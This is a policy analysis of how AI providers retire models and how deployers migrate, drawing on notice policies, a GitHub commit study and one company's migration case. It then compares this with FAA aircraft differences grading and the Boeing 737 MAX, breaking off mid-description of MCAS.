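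Anchoring only partly protects behaviour on requests unlike those used in training. After a small model learned to solve maths problems, 36.3% of its short factual answers changed in substance. Anchoring on multiple-choice questions reduced this only to 29.4%, but adding written questions reduced it to 12.3%. No update met even a 10% limit on unwanted changes in open-ended chat. A low average can also hide a serious local failure. One anchored update, meant to alter 400 facts, changed only 5.3% of decisions outside its declared area, but it changed about 90% of the answers on related subjects that should have stayed the same.

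All of these were narrow updates to an existing model, with at most a few thousand training examples. A provider releasing a new generation intends to improve behaviour almost everywhere, so it would be much harder to specify in advance what should stay the same.

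## Retirement notices and forced migration

Once a provider withdraws a closed model, requests to it either fail or go to a different model. Deployers have only the notice period to test a successor and adjust their prompts.

### What providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model (one offered for ordinary production use). Image models and specialised variants, such as those tuned for programming, get at least three months. A preview model may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods if safety or compliance concerns require it.

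Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model. For each active model, it also gives a date, about a year after release, before which it won't retire the model. Models can stay active past that date, as Claude Haiku 4.5 has since 15 October 2026. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for several models in the first half of 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days.

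Google publishes an earliest shutdown date for generally available Gemini models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews, according to Kim (2026) in *When the Model Retires*. Recently, though, it has often kept an old model's name working and sent the requests to a newer model. For example, Google made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026, then deprecated it on 8 October and routed its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its release notes.

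Google also wrote on 18 September that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, on 2 November and began rerouting requests for them on 1 December. Google lists breaking changes between these models and their replacements, including stricter checks on tool calls, so some software may fail even though the old model names still work.

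Notices from late 2026 ranged from six months to nothing:

| Model | Notice | Takes effect | Days | What happens to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October | 1 April 2027 | 182 | They fail |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October | 14 January 2027 | 92 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November | 22 January 2027 | 60 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November | 1 December | 29 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
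| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December | 15 December | 14 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October | 8 October | 0 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, also upgrades many customers automatically. Generally available models last 18 months there. When a version retires, Microsoft moves standard deployments to its replacement, one region at a time. It also upgrades preview deployments, with at least 30 days' notice. Customers with provisioned deployments, which reserve capacity, have to migrate those deployments themselves. According to Microsoft's guide for government customers, for example, standard deployments of the first GPT-4o snapshot moved to GPT-4.1 on 31 March 2026 where a matching offering existed.

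Automatic upgrades keep a service running but do not preserve its behaviour. That is probably a good trade-off for a simple chat assistant. For software that depends on a model's exact output, an error that engineers notice at once may do less harm than a different model answering under the old name.

A model's retirement date can also depend on who supplies it. On 7 May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its Copilot programming assistant 25 days' notice. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement from Azure for 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* postponed the retirement of one image model by more than five months. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found a retirement date of 20 October 2026 on one Google platform and no date on another.

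These minimum periods depend on the kind of model or the platform, not on how differently the replacement behaves, although that difference largely determines how much work a deployer has to do.

### OpenAI's notice of 14 October 2026

The October notice covers five snapshots: two of GPT-4o and one each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. OpenAI gave three months' notice for them, but the six-month minimum seems to apply because none is a preview or resembles OpenAI's examples of specialised variants.

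Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that the entry gives no reason. OpenAI also left the notice out of its October changelog. There are several possible explanations:

- OpenAI may have used its exception for safety or compliance. Three more months of service make an urgent danger unlikely, but they would be consistent with a legal or contractual deadline. OpenAI hasn't mentioned either.
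- It may have abandoned the six-month rule. But it gave GPT-5.1 six months' notice only two weeks earlier, and the rule is still on its website.
- The date may be a mistake. An OpenAI email in April wrongly listed an embedding model for shutdown. But Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) found the January date unchanged on 26 November.
- OpenAI may think that removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, which set off the second user protest, was warning enough. But OpenAI said then that the models would remain available in the API.

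The notice is therefore half the usual minimum, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained why. Outsiders can't tell whether the exception applies, so they can't tell whether this is a breach. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to say when it is using the exception, which makes the six-month promise hard to rely on.

There was another short notice that month. On 1 October, OpenAI gave 97 days' notice for the speech model tts-1, although in August it had given six months for the transcription model whisper-1. It may have given less notice because it regards tts-1 as a specialised variant. It also brought forward the last day for starting new fine-tuning jobs, from 6 January to 15 December.

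OpenAI recommends replacing all five snapshots with GPT-6 Luna, which costs less per token. According to Digital Matters, GPT-6 Luna also reasons by default, which can slow replies, raise the total cost and break tool calls in older plugins. Customers who fine-tuned the old models have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching, but its evaluation service was due to close on 30 November, halfway through the notice period.

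On the OpenAI Developer Forum, a developer described the January shutdown as "without required notice". Nobody had replied by late November.

### What happens when a model disappears

Kim studied how developers respond to retirements by searching GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Each saved change, called a commit, usually has a short message. Kim searched these messages for the names of retired models together with terms such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "model_not_found", and found 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned models or services that had already shut down.

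Two researchers read a sample of 300 matches and agreed that only 62% were genuine moves away from a retired model. Some of the others only updated a list of models. False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted the results. This raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% interval 79 to 84).

Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of the shutdown, and 45% came more than three months after it. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones. Of the 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% were late the first time and the same share were late the second time.

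Some applications failed without anyone noticing. In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations in the sample, the software caught the error and presented something else as a normal result, such as an apology, an empty answer or a demonstration mode. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Most of the fixes were small. The typical application that only sent prompts to a model needed six new lines of code, compared with 693 for one that used a fine-tuned model. In 93% of cases the developer only replaced the model's name, without adding a layer that would make the next switch easier. Just 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a test suite. This suggests that many developers changed models without checking for negative flips, although some may have tested without saying so.

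### Does longer notice help?

Kim's most striking comparison is between Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, after which 89% of migrations were late, and OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants API, after which only 13% were. But the 13% comes from a single product. OpenAI's overall figure was 66%. Its other retirements show a much weaker pattern:

| Withdrawn product | Notice in days | Late migrations |
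|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

(Kim gives the last figure as 13% in the text and 14% in the table of results.)

Across thirteen retirements, the rank correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, which could be chance (*p* = 0.06). It weakens to about −0.3 for the eleven retirements that remain in Kim's table without the Assistants API. The Assistants API was unusual because it was a whole interface rather than a model. Developers had to rewrite software to leave it, which may have made them plan ahead.

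Kim also estimated that the odds of a late migration fall by roughly three-quarters when notice is about 2.7 times as long. This estimate is less precise than its thousands of commits make it look, because everyone affected by a retirement gets the same notice. There are only about a dozen observations of the effect of notice, and they also differ in provider and product.

The search terms probably exaggerate how late people migrate. Someone whose application has just failed is likely to write "model_not_found" or "retired" in the commit message. Someone who switched months earlier to get a better model might write only "upgrade to GPT-5", and the search would miss it. The sample hints at this, since 42% of genuine moves away from Anthropic's models before the shutdown date already described something broken, which a future retirement can't easily explain. Abandoned applications bias the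 result the other way, because they fail and nobody fixes them.

The two researchers classed only 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product. Another 45% were planned changes that mentioned no breakage, and 14% were tidying up. If those shares hold generally, about a third of all migrations were repairs after a shutdown, far fewer than the 82% that were late.

Requests to a model do not always fail on its official shutdown date, although Kim assumes that they all do. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, an event included in Kim's study, it pointed the model's name to a newer preview. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that codex-mini-latest still worked four days after its scheduled end.

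The study gives good evidence that late migration is common among public GitHub projects, many of which may be hobby projects, but much weaker evidence about how much a longer notice period would help. In several retirements with six months' notice, most developers still migrated late, so whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it probably matters as much as how early it is sent. Some developers learned of a retirement only when their requests to the model returned an error. Kim suggests putting warnings in the API's replies and having software checks fail before the shutdown date. OpenAI now lets programs look up a model's shutdown date, which would make such a check easy to write.

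Providers have little commercial reason to give more notice, since only 8% of the migrations went to a different provider. Kim draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing that longer notice costs the provider little if customers stay anyway. But Kim does not account for the cost of running the old model for longer.

### One migration from start to finish

When Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in its question-answering service, it needed a model that would work in all its regions, answer quickly and cost no more than the old one. It also preferred an answer of "I don't know" to a confident wrong one, but most automatic scoring methods count both as failures.

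Casey and colleagues began with eleven models that had passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and hosting. They then removed those that couldn't reliably produce the required XML. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also failed until the team added examples of correct output to its prompt.

Next they needed to grade thousands of answers. People are slow and automatic graders make mistakes, so they measured the automatic graders' mistakes first. Three people graded 146 answers together. They disagreed about whether an answer was wrong if it left out one item of a list, and in one case a grader had misread the source.

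Comparing the automatic graders with these judgments revealed large differences. On Verint's own questions, a widely used score called RAGAS correctness accepted an estimated 69% of wrong answers. The company's best grader, a language model that checked each answer against the source texts, accepted 37.5% of wrong answers and 90.5% of right ones. Casey and colleagues dropped one of their three test sets because it contained too few wrong answers to measure how often a grader would accept one.

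The two error rates make it possible to interpret the grader's verdicts. Suppose that an answer is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone grades it. If the grader accepts it, the probability that it is right is

0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%.

If the grader rejects it, the probability is

0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.625) = 13%.

Suppose the grader accepts 70% of the old model's answers and 80% of the new one's. The estimated share of right answers is 0.70 × 71% + 0.30 × 13%, or about 54%, for the old model, and about 59% for the new one. The new model's lead shrinks from ten points to about six. Because 146 answers are too few to determine the error rates exactly, Casey and colleagues repeated this calculation with many plausible rates to get a range for the true difference.

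Starting from even odds is cautious because it pulls both estimates towards the middle. This makes real differences look smaller, so the results are better for ranking models than for stating their accuracy.

Verint ruled out three models because the evidence didn't show that they were better than Claude 3 Haiku. This was stricter than the written procedure, which removes a model only if it is measurably worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest estimated accuracy, 12.8 percentage points above Claude 3 Haiku on Verint's own questions, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions listed. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, which was cheap and available in all four, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that included files.

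Casey and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite by rewriting it by hand following Amazon's advice, using Amazon's automatic prompt optimiser, and using MIPROv2, a research tool that searches for better prompts. MIPROv2 raised estimated accuracy on Verint's questions by up to 8 points, partly by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but it didn't improve results on a public test set. Amazon's optimiser made results on that set about 3 points worse. Putting key instructions in capitals looked slightly helpful. None of the new prompts was clearly better on both sets. Tursio, by contrast, had to rewrite its prompts to get back to a perfect score, so a deployer can't know in advance whether rewriting prompts will help.

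Verint's method compares total accuracy, so it could miss negative flips that matter to a particular customer. Verint tested only English, although the service supports several languages. A team repeating the work could reuse the human judgments but might not be able to reuse the grader, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic retired that model from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, and a team without access to it would have to calibrate a new grader before making any comparisons.

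### Why providers retire models

Companies seem to retire models mainly to free up capacity, which is the reason Anthropic gives for its own retirements. Each model needs its weights loaded on expensive chips, however few people use it. Google also cited capacity in September 2026 when it limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users.

OpenAI said in an April 2026 email, copied in *Deprecation notice*, that withdrawing a long list of models would "improve reliability and simplify model selection". Developers in the thread were unconvinced, and one objected that many people had spent a disproportionate amount of time fine-tuning models that OpenAI was now shutting down. Offering fewer models may well make OpenAI's service more reliable overall, but it does little for customers whose own products were reliable until OpenAI withdrew the models they used.

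A year earlier, Ted Sanders of OpenAI had explained why the company wasn't yet withdrawing o3-mini (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that any new model would do worse on some prompts, especially those tuned to an older model's quirks. He added that OpenAI didn't want to make developers change models every few months, but that withdrawing a model might make sense once most had switched happily. That is a reasonable test of whether a successor is good enough for most people, but it doesn't protect the minority who stay because the successor doesn't work for them.

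### Ways to keep an old model

OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It publishes no price and refers developers to its sales team, so this option is likely to suit only large customers. Azure's provisioned deployments let customers decide when to switch models but don't keep a retired model running.

OpenAI used to make a broader exception for fine-tuned models. According to a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI shut down a GPT-3.5 snapshot in September 2024 but scheduled customers' fine-tuned versions of it to run until October 2026.

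Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights, but deployers can't send requests to stored weights. The company has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of its chat product can still choose the model. Others can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. It picked Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users were fond of it, and it makes no such promise for other models. Besides users and research, Anthropic cites the welfare of the models, which might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. It considers this the most speculative of its reasons.

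Open weights give a deployer the most control. Verint chose Qwen3-32B, which it could in principle run itself if every host dropped the model. Verint would then have to pay for the hardware and maintain the serving software, and it would get no fixes from a provider. A deployer that relies on someone else to host an open-weight model can still lose it, as users of Together AI did when the company redirected a Mistral model's name to another model. Keeping any old model running also lets a deployer fall back on it for risky requests, though this means hosting two models.

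Continued access would also help researchers who want to repeat an experiment. Google's rerouting is worse for them than an ordinary shutdown because it can go unnoticed. Someone who reruns an experiment on gemini-2.5-pro now gets answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash, and could publish them as a failed replication.

Saving every output during the original study lets others recheck the analysis, but they can't test new questions on the retired model. Even saved outputs are hard to find later. In October 2026, someone asked on the OpenAI Developer Forum for archived replies from a GPT-3.5 snapshot that had been shut down two years earlier, and had received no answer by 23 November.

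## How aviation grades differences between aircraft

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, regulators compare it with one that pilots already fly. How much the two differ determines how much training and testing those pilots need. The notice periods for AI models, by contrast, do not depend on how much the new version differs from the old one.

In 1991, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, first published its method for grading differences between aircraft. The FAA issued the current version, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (Advisory Circular 120-53C), on 11 September 2025 to replace version 120-53B from 2013.

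### Guidance and binding rules

The circular is guidance. It has no legal force of its own, and a manufacturer can propose another way to comply with the regulations. The binding duties come from Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations:

- Section 61.31 requires a pilot in command to hold a type rating for any large aircraft, any turbojet aeroplane, and some others. A type rating is a permanent endorsement on a pilot's certificate, which shows that the pilot has completed the training and tests for one type of aircraft.
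- Sections 61.63 and 61.157 set out the training that a pilot needs for a type rating.
- Section 121.418 covers airline pilots who need differences training before they fly a variation of a familiar aircraft. They must repeat the whole initial course, except for any parts that the FAA finds unnecessary.

Under the last rule, once the FAA decides pilots need differences training, anyone who leaves out part of the course has to justify the omission by comparing the two aircraft.

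The guidance also matters more in practice than its legal status suggests, because each airline needs FAA inspectors to approve its training programme, and the inspectors use the results of these comparisons as their standard.

### Who makes the comparison

A Flight Standardization Board is a group of FAA staff that evaluates a new or modified aircraft. It decides which type rating pilots need, recommends training for that rating, and sets the minimum training for pilots who move between similar aircraft.

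The manufacturer usually starts the process when it applies for design approval. It names a base aircraft, which pilots already know, and a candidate aircraft, which the board will evaluate. It then lists the differences, proposes a level for each one, and suggests tests. The board and the manufacturer agree in advance what counts as a pass. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to aim for low levels, because airlines pay for extra training. The board can reject a proposal and set stricter requirements.

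The choice of base aircraft can affect the result. If a manufacturer compared each new model only with the one before it, every step might look small even after the design had changed greatly. The FAA therefore wants a base aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the total change over the design's lifetime.

For pilots' ratings, US regulations define a type as a make and basic model of aircraft, including any modifications that "do not change its handling or flight characteristics". Handling is how the aircraft responds when the pilot moves the controls. Flight characteristics are its natural responses in the air, for example when the landing gear comes down. Two aircraft can therefore look different and still belong to the same type if they fly alike.

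### Five levels of training

The board gives each difference a level from A to E, according to the training that pilots need:

- Level A is self-instruction. Pilots read a bulletin or a revised page of the manual, and the FAA assumes that they have understood it. This is enough if a radio panel has moved, or if a new engine mount lets through more vibration.
- Level B is aided instruction, such as a lecture, a video or a computer lesson. It suits differences that need explanation or emphasis. The FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular No. 120-53A, Crew Qualification and Pilot Type Rating Requirements* (2007) gives the example of the hydraulic systems in the Boeing 757-200 and 767-200.
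- Level C requires a device on which pilots can practise using one system or doing one task, because knowing about the difference is not enough. A different flight management system, the computer that pilots use to plan and follow a route, may need this. The device can be an interactive computer program or a mock-up of the cockpit.
- Level D requires a device that simulates flight in real time, because pilots have to use several skills together. The FAA put the different displays and switch positions of the 767-200 and 767-400 at this level.
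- Level E requires a full flight simulator of one of the two highest grades, or the aircraft itself. It usually applies when two aircraft handle very differently. The trade publication AIN reported that a board had chosen level E for the Mitsubishi MU-2, a small twin-engined aircraft with a controversial safety record.

The largest step is between levels B and C, where pilots go from learning about a difference to practising with it. At level D, pilots must also combine skills under a realistic workload.

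ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, complained in *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021) that the boundaries between levels were not always clear. The FAA defined levels A and B by teaching method, but C and D by equipment. The committee wanted to define every level by what the pilot has to learn. In its example, the five levels stood for basic knowledge, complex knowledge, independent skills, interrelated skills and complex skills. The 2025 circular describes these learning needs, but it still ties levels C to E to particular classes of device.

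The committee also objected to two of the conditions for level A: that procedures hardly change, and that safety does not suffer if a pilot never reads the information or forgets it. It argued that a new limit in the flight manual may be vital to safety, yet a pilot can learn it just by reading. The FAA kept both conditions in 2025.

A 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* for the Boeing 737 supports the committee's objection. The 737-800's maximum take-off weight is 7,000 pounds lower than the newer 737-8's. For pilots moving from the 737-8 to the 737-800, the lower limit is a level A difference, even though forgetting it could affect safety. In practice, the level seems to reflect how hard a difference is to learn more than how dangerous it would be to forget.

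### Five levels of checking

The board sets a separate level for checking, which determines how pilots must show that they have learned the difference. The two highest levels use a proficiency check, which tests knowledge and flying skill against official standards.

| Level | What pilots must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing straight after training; later routine checks should cover the difference | A new audio system |
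| B | Pass an oral, written or computer test on a task or system | A collision-avoidance system |
| C | Show in a suitable device that they can use a system or carry out particular manoeuvres | Using the flight guidance system in each relevant phase of a flight |
| D | Pass a partial proficiency check in real time that covers all the relevant differences | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Pass a full proficiency check in a high-grade simulator or the aircraft | The MU-2 |

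The training and checking levels need not match. In one of the FAA's sample tables, the new audio system requires level B training but only level A checking, so pilots attend a lesson without taking a test afterwards. The FAA writes this as B/A, with training first.

The board assigns no level to a difference that affects neither flight safety nor the knowledge, skills or abilities a pilot needs, such as new fabric on the passenger seats. Other cases may be less obvious, so a manufacturer that modifies an existing design should give the FAA any data behind its judgement that a feature has no effect. The board can then question what the manufacturer wants to leave out.

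### Changes that need no test flight

The board runs only the tests it needs. For simple changes, it may run none and decide by analysing the design and existing data. Such a change must not affect handling, make a significant difference to systems or procedures, or require more than level B training. Typical examples are a new maximum weight, a minor electronics upgrade, and the conversion of a passenger aircraft to carry cargo.

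In 2018, for instance, the board analysed a freighter conversion of the 737-800. The freighter has a large cargo door, extra smoke detectors and no flight-deck door, but the board found it functionally equivalent to the original. According to the FAA's draft report, every difference is at level A for both training and checking.

### T1 and T2: flying the candidate without training

Test 1, or T1, establishes whether level A or B is enough. The test pilots have experience and current practice on the base aircraft but no training on the candidate. They take a flight check in the base aircraft or a simulator to show how well they normally fly, then another in the candidate. If they pass, the board assigns level A or B. If they fail, testing generally continues with T2 and T3. A manufacturer that expects its aircraft to need more than level B can skip T1.

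T2 compares how the two aircraft handle. The pilots, again with no training on the candidate, fly a set of normal and emergency manoeuvres in the base aircraft and then repeat them in the candidate, although the board can allow a simulator for either part. Board members judge whether the pilots meet the official standards and how much harder the manoeuvres are for them in the candidate. A safety pilot from the manufacturer can run checklists, adjust systems and make routine calls, but must not help with the handling.

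T2 is informative because the pilots get no training on the candidate aircraft before the test. They bring only the habits formed on the base aircraft. If those habits are good enough to fly the candidate, the two aircraft handle alike in the way that matters to pilots. If the board trained the pilots first, a good result might show only that the training had worked.

Passing T2 allows the board to assign level B, C or D, and the process moves on to T3. Failing it leads to level E and a separate type rating. An aircraft fails if the board finds a major handling difference in a critical phase of flight, or many smaller differences that together call for training in a simulator or aircraft. The manufacturer then has to put a type rating course through T5. Because the two aircraft may still have a lot in common, the manufacturer can use the T2 results to argue for a shorter course for pilots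 who already fly the base aircraft.

The board can complete T2 by analysis, without a flight, if engineering or flight-test data show that handling has not changed significantly. It can also include parts of T2 in T3. Both options save time, but an analysis is less likely to reveal an unexpected difficulty, because no untrained pilot tries the candidate.

### T3 and T5: testing the course

T3 evaluates the training as well as the aircraft. The pilots take the manufacturer's proposed differences course and then go through two phases:

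1. They take a check, which may be a full or partial proficiency check or a test on particular systems.
2. They fly the candidate, or a simulator, as they would on an airline route, with typical weather, airports and air traffic control. This phase also explores the effects of faulty equipment and of pilots' mistakes.

The second phase is needed because a short, structured check covers only part of what a pilot needs to know. The board chooses scenarios by considering how likely a failure is, how serious it would be, and how soon pilots would notice and correct it.

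If the pilots pass, the board confirms level B, C or D and approves the proposed training. If they fail because the course was poor, the manufacturer can improve it and try again with different pilots. The board may assign level E if the pilots fail repeatedly at level D, or if they need almost as much training as newcomers to the aircraft.

A failed test does not normally lead to a lower level. A manufacturer that fails T3 at level D can later pass at D or end up at E. To seek level C or lower, it needs a new proposal based on a real change, such as a redesigned aircraft or much better training equipment.

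T5 evaluates a complete type rating course. The board uses it for an aircraft that the manufacturer doesn't compare with an earlier one, or that has failed T2 or T3. The pilots can train in a simulator, but for an entirely new rating they must take the final test in a real aircraft. If they fail, the manufacturer has to change the course or the checks and will normally need a retest, because there is no level above E.

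The other two tests concern recent practice. T4 checks whether pilots can safely practise a system or procedure less often than the board first recommended. T6 checks whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft can count towards the recent experience required to fly another. For T6, pilots with no training on the candidate aircraft make at least three take-offs and landings in it without the autopilot.

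### How much a few test pilots can show

The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the number of test pilots. For large passenger aircraft, the group must include pilots of varying experience from airlines that expect to fly the aircraft. When the board compared the 737-10 with the 737-8 in May and June 2026, it used eight pilots with 2,600 to 35,000 hours of experience.

The range of experience is useful because a very experienced pilot may cope easily with a difference that would trouble a newer one. But eight pilots can easily miss an uncommon problem. If a difference would trouble one pilot in 20, there is a 66% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself eight times) that it would trouble none of the eight.

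The board also considers experience from airline service, and it can revise its report to correct such mistakes at any time while the aircraft remains in use. By then, however, airlines are already carrying passengers on the aircraft.

### Reading a differences table

The board publishes its results in a report for each aircraft. The detailed differences tables cover one pair of aircraft at a time. This row applies to pilots who move from the 737-800 to the 737-8, a model in the 737 MAX series:

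| Design area | Difference | Flight characteristics change? | Procedures change? | Training | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel layout | New two-position landing gear lever | No | Yes | B | B |

The older lever has three positions. The new one does not change how the aircraft flies, but pilots have to use it differently. They therefore need a lesson and a short test on it, but no simulator time.

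A master differences requirements table summarises the detailed tables. Each cell gives the highest training level and the highest checking level for a pair of aircraft. The entry for moving from the 737 Next Generation series, which includes the 737-800, to the 737 MAX series is E*/B, where the asterisk refers to a special training course.

The E* and the B in that cell come from different rows. The E* comes from three simulator exercises that were added after the 737 MAX accidents and require only level A checking. The B for checking comes from rows such as the one for the landing gear lever. An E in the master table therefore does not mean that pilots need a simulator for every difference.

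A grade based on the highest level also doesn't reflect how many differences there are. The table for the 737-800 and 737-8 lists 75 design differences, all at level A or B. Under the master table's rule, a single level B difference would give the same overall grade as all 75 together. The FAA asks boards to consider whether many differences combined would require more than level D training, but it provides no formula for adding them up, so boards must use their judgement.

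### Why direction matters

The required level can depend on the direction of the move. Going from the 737 MAX to the Next Generation requires only B/B, while the reverse requires E*/B.

For example, the 737-8 has an engine transfer switch that the 737-800 lacks. Pilots who move to the 737-8 need a lesson and a test on the switch (B/B), while those who go back only need to read that it isn't there (A/A).

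Moving to an older design can be harder than moving to a newer one. Next Generation aircraft can have either of two display layouts. Moving from the older layout to the newer one requires C/B, but the reverse requires D/C, probably because the newer layout combines information that pilots using the older one have to gather from separate instruments.

The board does not assume that a result for moving from one aircraft to another also holds for the reverse move, or that aircraft it has not compared are similar. The FAA's master table marks moves between the MAX and the 737 Classic series, which preceded the Next Generation, as "Not Evaluated", and an airline can't treat that entry as level A.

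Comparing the two directions can also reveal inconsistent judgements. The spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift, are electronically controlled on the 737-8 and mechanically controlled on the 737-800. For this difference, the tables record a change in flight characteristics when pilots move back to the 737-800, but not when they move to the 737-8. The level is B/B both ways, so the inconsistency does not affect training here, but it is still a reason for caution because flight characteristics help define a type.

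### How airlines apply the minimum

The master table sets a minimum for every airline, but airlines operate different mixes of aircraft, so each one draws up its own table, called operator differences requirements. The base aircraft is usually the one that the airline's pilots qualified on first or the one that it has most of. The FAA inspector responsible for the airline has to approve the table.

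Suppose an airline flies only Next Generation 737s. If they all have the same displays and autopilot equipment, A/A may be enough for pilots who switch between them. If some have the older display layout and others the newer one, the airline must provide level C training for pilots switching in one direction and level D for those switching in the other.

Airlines can use a more demanding training method than the minimum. For example, an airline that has no separate trainer for a flight management system can use its full simulator, even though the difference is only at level C. Airlines can also add less demanding methods, such as a lecture, but these cannot replace the required device. Pilots who fly several related aircraft must meet the requirements for each relevant pair of aircraft.

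The same scale applies when an airline, rather than the manufacturer, modifies an aircraft. The inspector considers whether the modification affects any knowledge, skills or abilities that matter to flight safety. If it does, the airline should describe the difference, analyse its effects and propose training. The FAA can accept the proposal or have a board test some or all of it.

### When aircraft share a type rating

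The rules on shared ratings depend on the training level and on the type certificate, which is the approval of an aircraft's design:

| Aircraft from the same manufacturer | Training differences up to level D | Training differences at level E |
|---|---|---|
| Same type certificate | Same type rating | Different type ratings |
| Different type certificates | Different type ratings, which the FAA may treat as common | Different type ratings |

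A common type rating links two separate ratings. Pilots who are qualified and current on the first aircraft can obtain the second rating after differences training and a check that covers only the differences. Boeing used this arrangement for the 757 and 767, and Airbus had a similar one called Cross Crew Qualification. In 2007, the FAA cited the safe record of both programmes as a reason to continue giving pilots credit for the first rating. The record is good evidence that shorter courses can work for aircraft designed to be alike, but it does not show how much difference such a course can safely cover.

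Level E does not always lead to a new rating. The FAA makes an exception for systems such as head-up displays, which project flight information into the pilot's view of the outside, and those that show an artificial or sensor-based image of what is ahead. Pilots may need a high-grade simulator to learn this equipment, even though the aircraft flies as it did before.

The 737 MAX is another exception. Pilots who move to it from the Next Generation need special training at level E*, but one B-737 rating covers every model from the 737-100 to the 737-10. The circular's list of exceptions does not include this case, but the wording "such as" allows for others. The board that chose level E for the MU-2 also avoided a strict rule, writing, according to AIN, that aircraft at this level were "normally eligible" for a type rating.

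ACT ARC considered the exception for head-up displays inconsistent with the general rule. It recommended reserving level E for aircraft that need separate ratings, and separately specifying the simulator features that pilots need for new equipment. That would have been clearer than the present system, in which a pilot who sees an E in the table can tell that the training is demanding, but not whether it leads to a new rating.

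### Europe's version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same five levels but makes some of the results binding. Under EASA's *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data Flight Crew Data* (2021), manufacturers supply operational suitability data, which cover the training pilots need for an aircraft. Airlines and training schools must follow some of these data, including the master tables for variants of a type and the subjects that need special emphasis, while other parts, such as the detailed course timetable, are recommendations. EASA also sets a third level for currency, the recent practice pilots need, so a cell in its master table might read D/B/B. Level E training normally means that the candidate aircraft is a different type. EASA leaves a difference ungraded if it has no effect on either safety or what pilots need to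 know and do, whereas the FAA does so only if it affects neither.

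## What the Boeing 737 MAX showed about grading differences

When the 737 MAX entered service in 2017, the FAA graded the change from the 737 Next Generation (NG) at level B. Pilots could complete the training in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Within two years, two MAX aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals repeatedly pushed the nose down.

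Two official investigations examined how the aircraft got that grade. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after an 18-month inquiry. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing accepted a statement of facts and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, and the department deferred prosecuting it for conspiracy to defraud the FAA.

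### What MCAS did

In 2011, Airbus was offering airlines a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737. Boeing thought it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it fitted larger engines to the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The engines on the previous version, the 737 NG, hang only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. One certification test is a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew that an airline flight would not normally include. In this turn the MAX's nose tended to rise, and pilots felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics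 Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots.
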